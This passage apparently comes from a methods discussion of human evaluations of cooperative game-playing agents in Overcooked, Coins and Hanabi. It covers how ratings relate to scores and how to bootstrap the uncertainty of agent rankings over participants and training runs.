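We may learn little about conventions from these results. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents in the original game mostly fail with new partners because those partners lead them into situations they never saw in training. They conclude that the game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. An agent that gets stuck in an unfamiliar situation will probably get a low score and a low rating, so the two measures can agree even if the agents' conventions make little difference.

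### Preferences that don't depend on coordination

Other qualities can affect people's preferences. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins. In the standard version, a player gets one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. The researchers trained selfish and considerate agents, and made a clumsy version of each by replacing half its moves with random ones.

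People preferred both considerate agents to both selfish ones, and the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled selfish one. Random moves make an agent harder to predict, but they probably also made the selfish agent less effective at taking other people's coins. A preference for one agent over another therefore doesn't show which is more predictable. In Hanabi, both players always have the same score, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

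McKee and colleagues also tried a measure that relies less on what people say. In an experiment with 301 people, each participant played one game with an agent and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. Ratings of how warm and competent the agent seemed predicted this choice better than the score did. The choice shows whether people's opinions of an agent affect what they do, but it can't show whether they left because the agent was unpredictable.

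### How certain a ranking is

A ranking based on average ratings can change if different people take part. Researchers can estimate how much by bootstrapping. A computer would draw 241 people at random from the 241 participants in the 2025 experiment, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, then recalculate the ranking. It would repeat this several thousand times. If the level-2 off-belief agent ranked above other-play in 98% of these samples, that result would not depend much on who took part. If it did so in only 60%, the researchers should treat the two as tied.

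Each time the computer draws a person, it has to include all of that person's ratings. Someone who gives one agent a high rating may do the same for the next, so treating their answers as coming from different people would misstate the uncertainty. Each person also rated only two of the eight agents, so some agents may have had more generous raters than others. To correct for this, researchers can estimate a separate effect for each person and each agent, as in the model for team scores, and repeat the estimate for every sample. This would help here because the researchers added some agents late in the experiment, which made the pairings uneven.

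Resampling people shows how certain a ranking of particular agents is. Comparing training methods also requires accounting for differences between training runs, since two other-play agents from separate runs may have different habits. Suppose each person rates one agent from each of two methods, and method A's agents get ratings 0.5 points higher than method B's on average. The gap varies between people with a standard deviation of 2 points, and average ratings for different runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 0.6. The table shows roughly how often A would rank higher once each source of uncertainty is included.

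| Number of people | Uncertainty about people only | Plus training runs, one per method | Plus training runs, eight per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | 70% | 84% |
| 100 | 99% | 72% | 92% |

With one agent per method, quadrupling the number of people hardly reduces the uncertainty about how the methods compare. Resampling can't reveal this uncertainty either, because a single agent gives no information about how much training runs differ. The 2025 Hanabi experiment used one agent of each type, so its ratings are stronger evidence about those agents than about their training methods. Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents with each method and chose one at random for each game, which allows researchers to resample the training runs as well as the people.

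The choice of agents affects a correlation between two measures even more. About a third of random samples of eight agents, drawn from the eight in the Hanabi experiment with repeats allowed, will leave out RandomBot. Without RandomBot, the correlation between ratings and scores with the mixed pool falls from 0.37 to 0.05. Resampling can't add kinds of agent that nobody tested, so even a wide range of results may understate the uncertainty.

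With so few agents, it is often clearer to leave them out one at a time and report every result. The correlation between ratings and known-unplayable plays is 0.33 with all eight agents, 0.06 without RandomBot, and about −0.16 without RandomBot and HolmesBot. The first figure alone would suggest that people like partners who waste lives. Siu and colleagues explain that RandomBot and HolmesBot lose so quickly that they rarely get the chance to play a card they know is unplayable.
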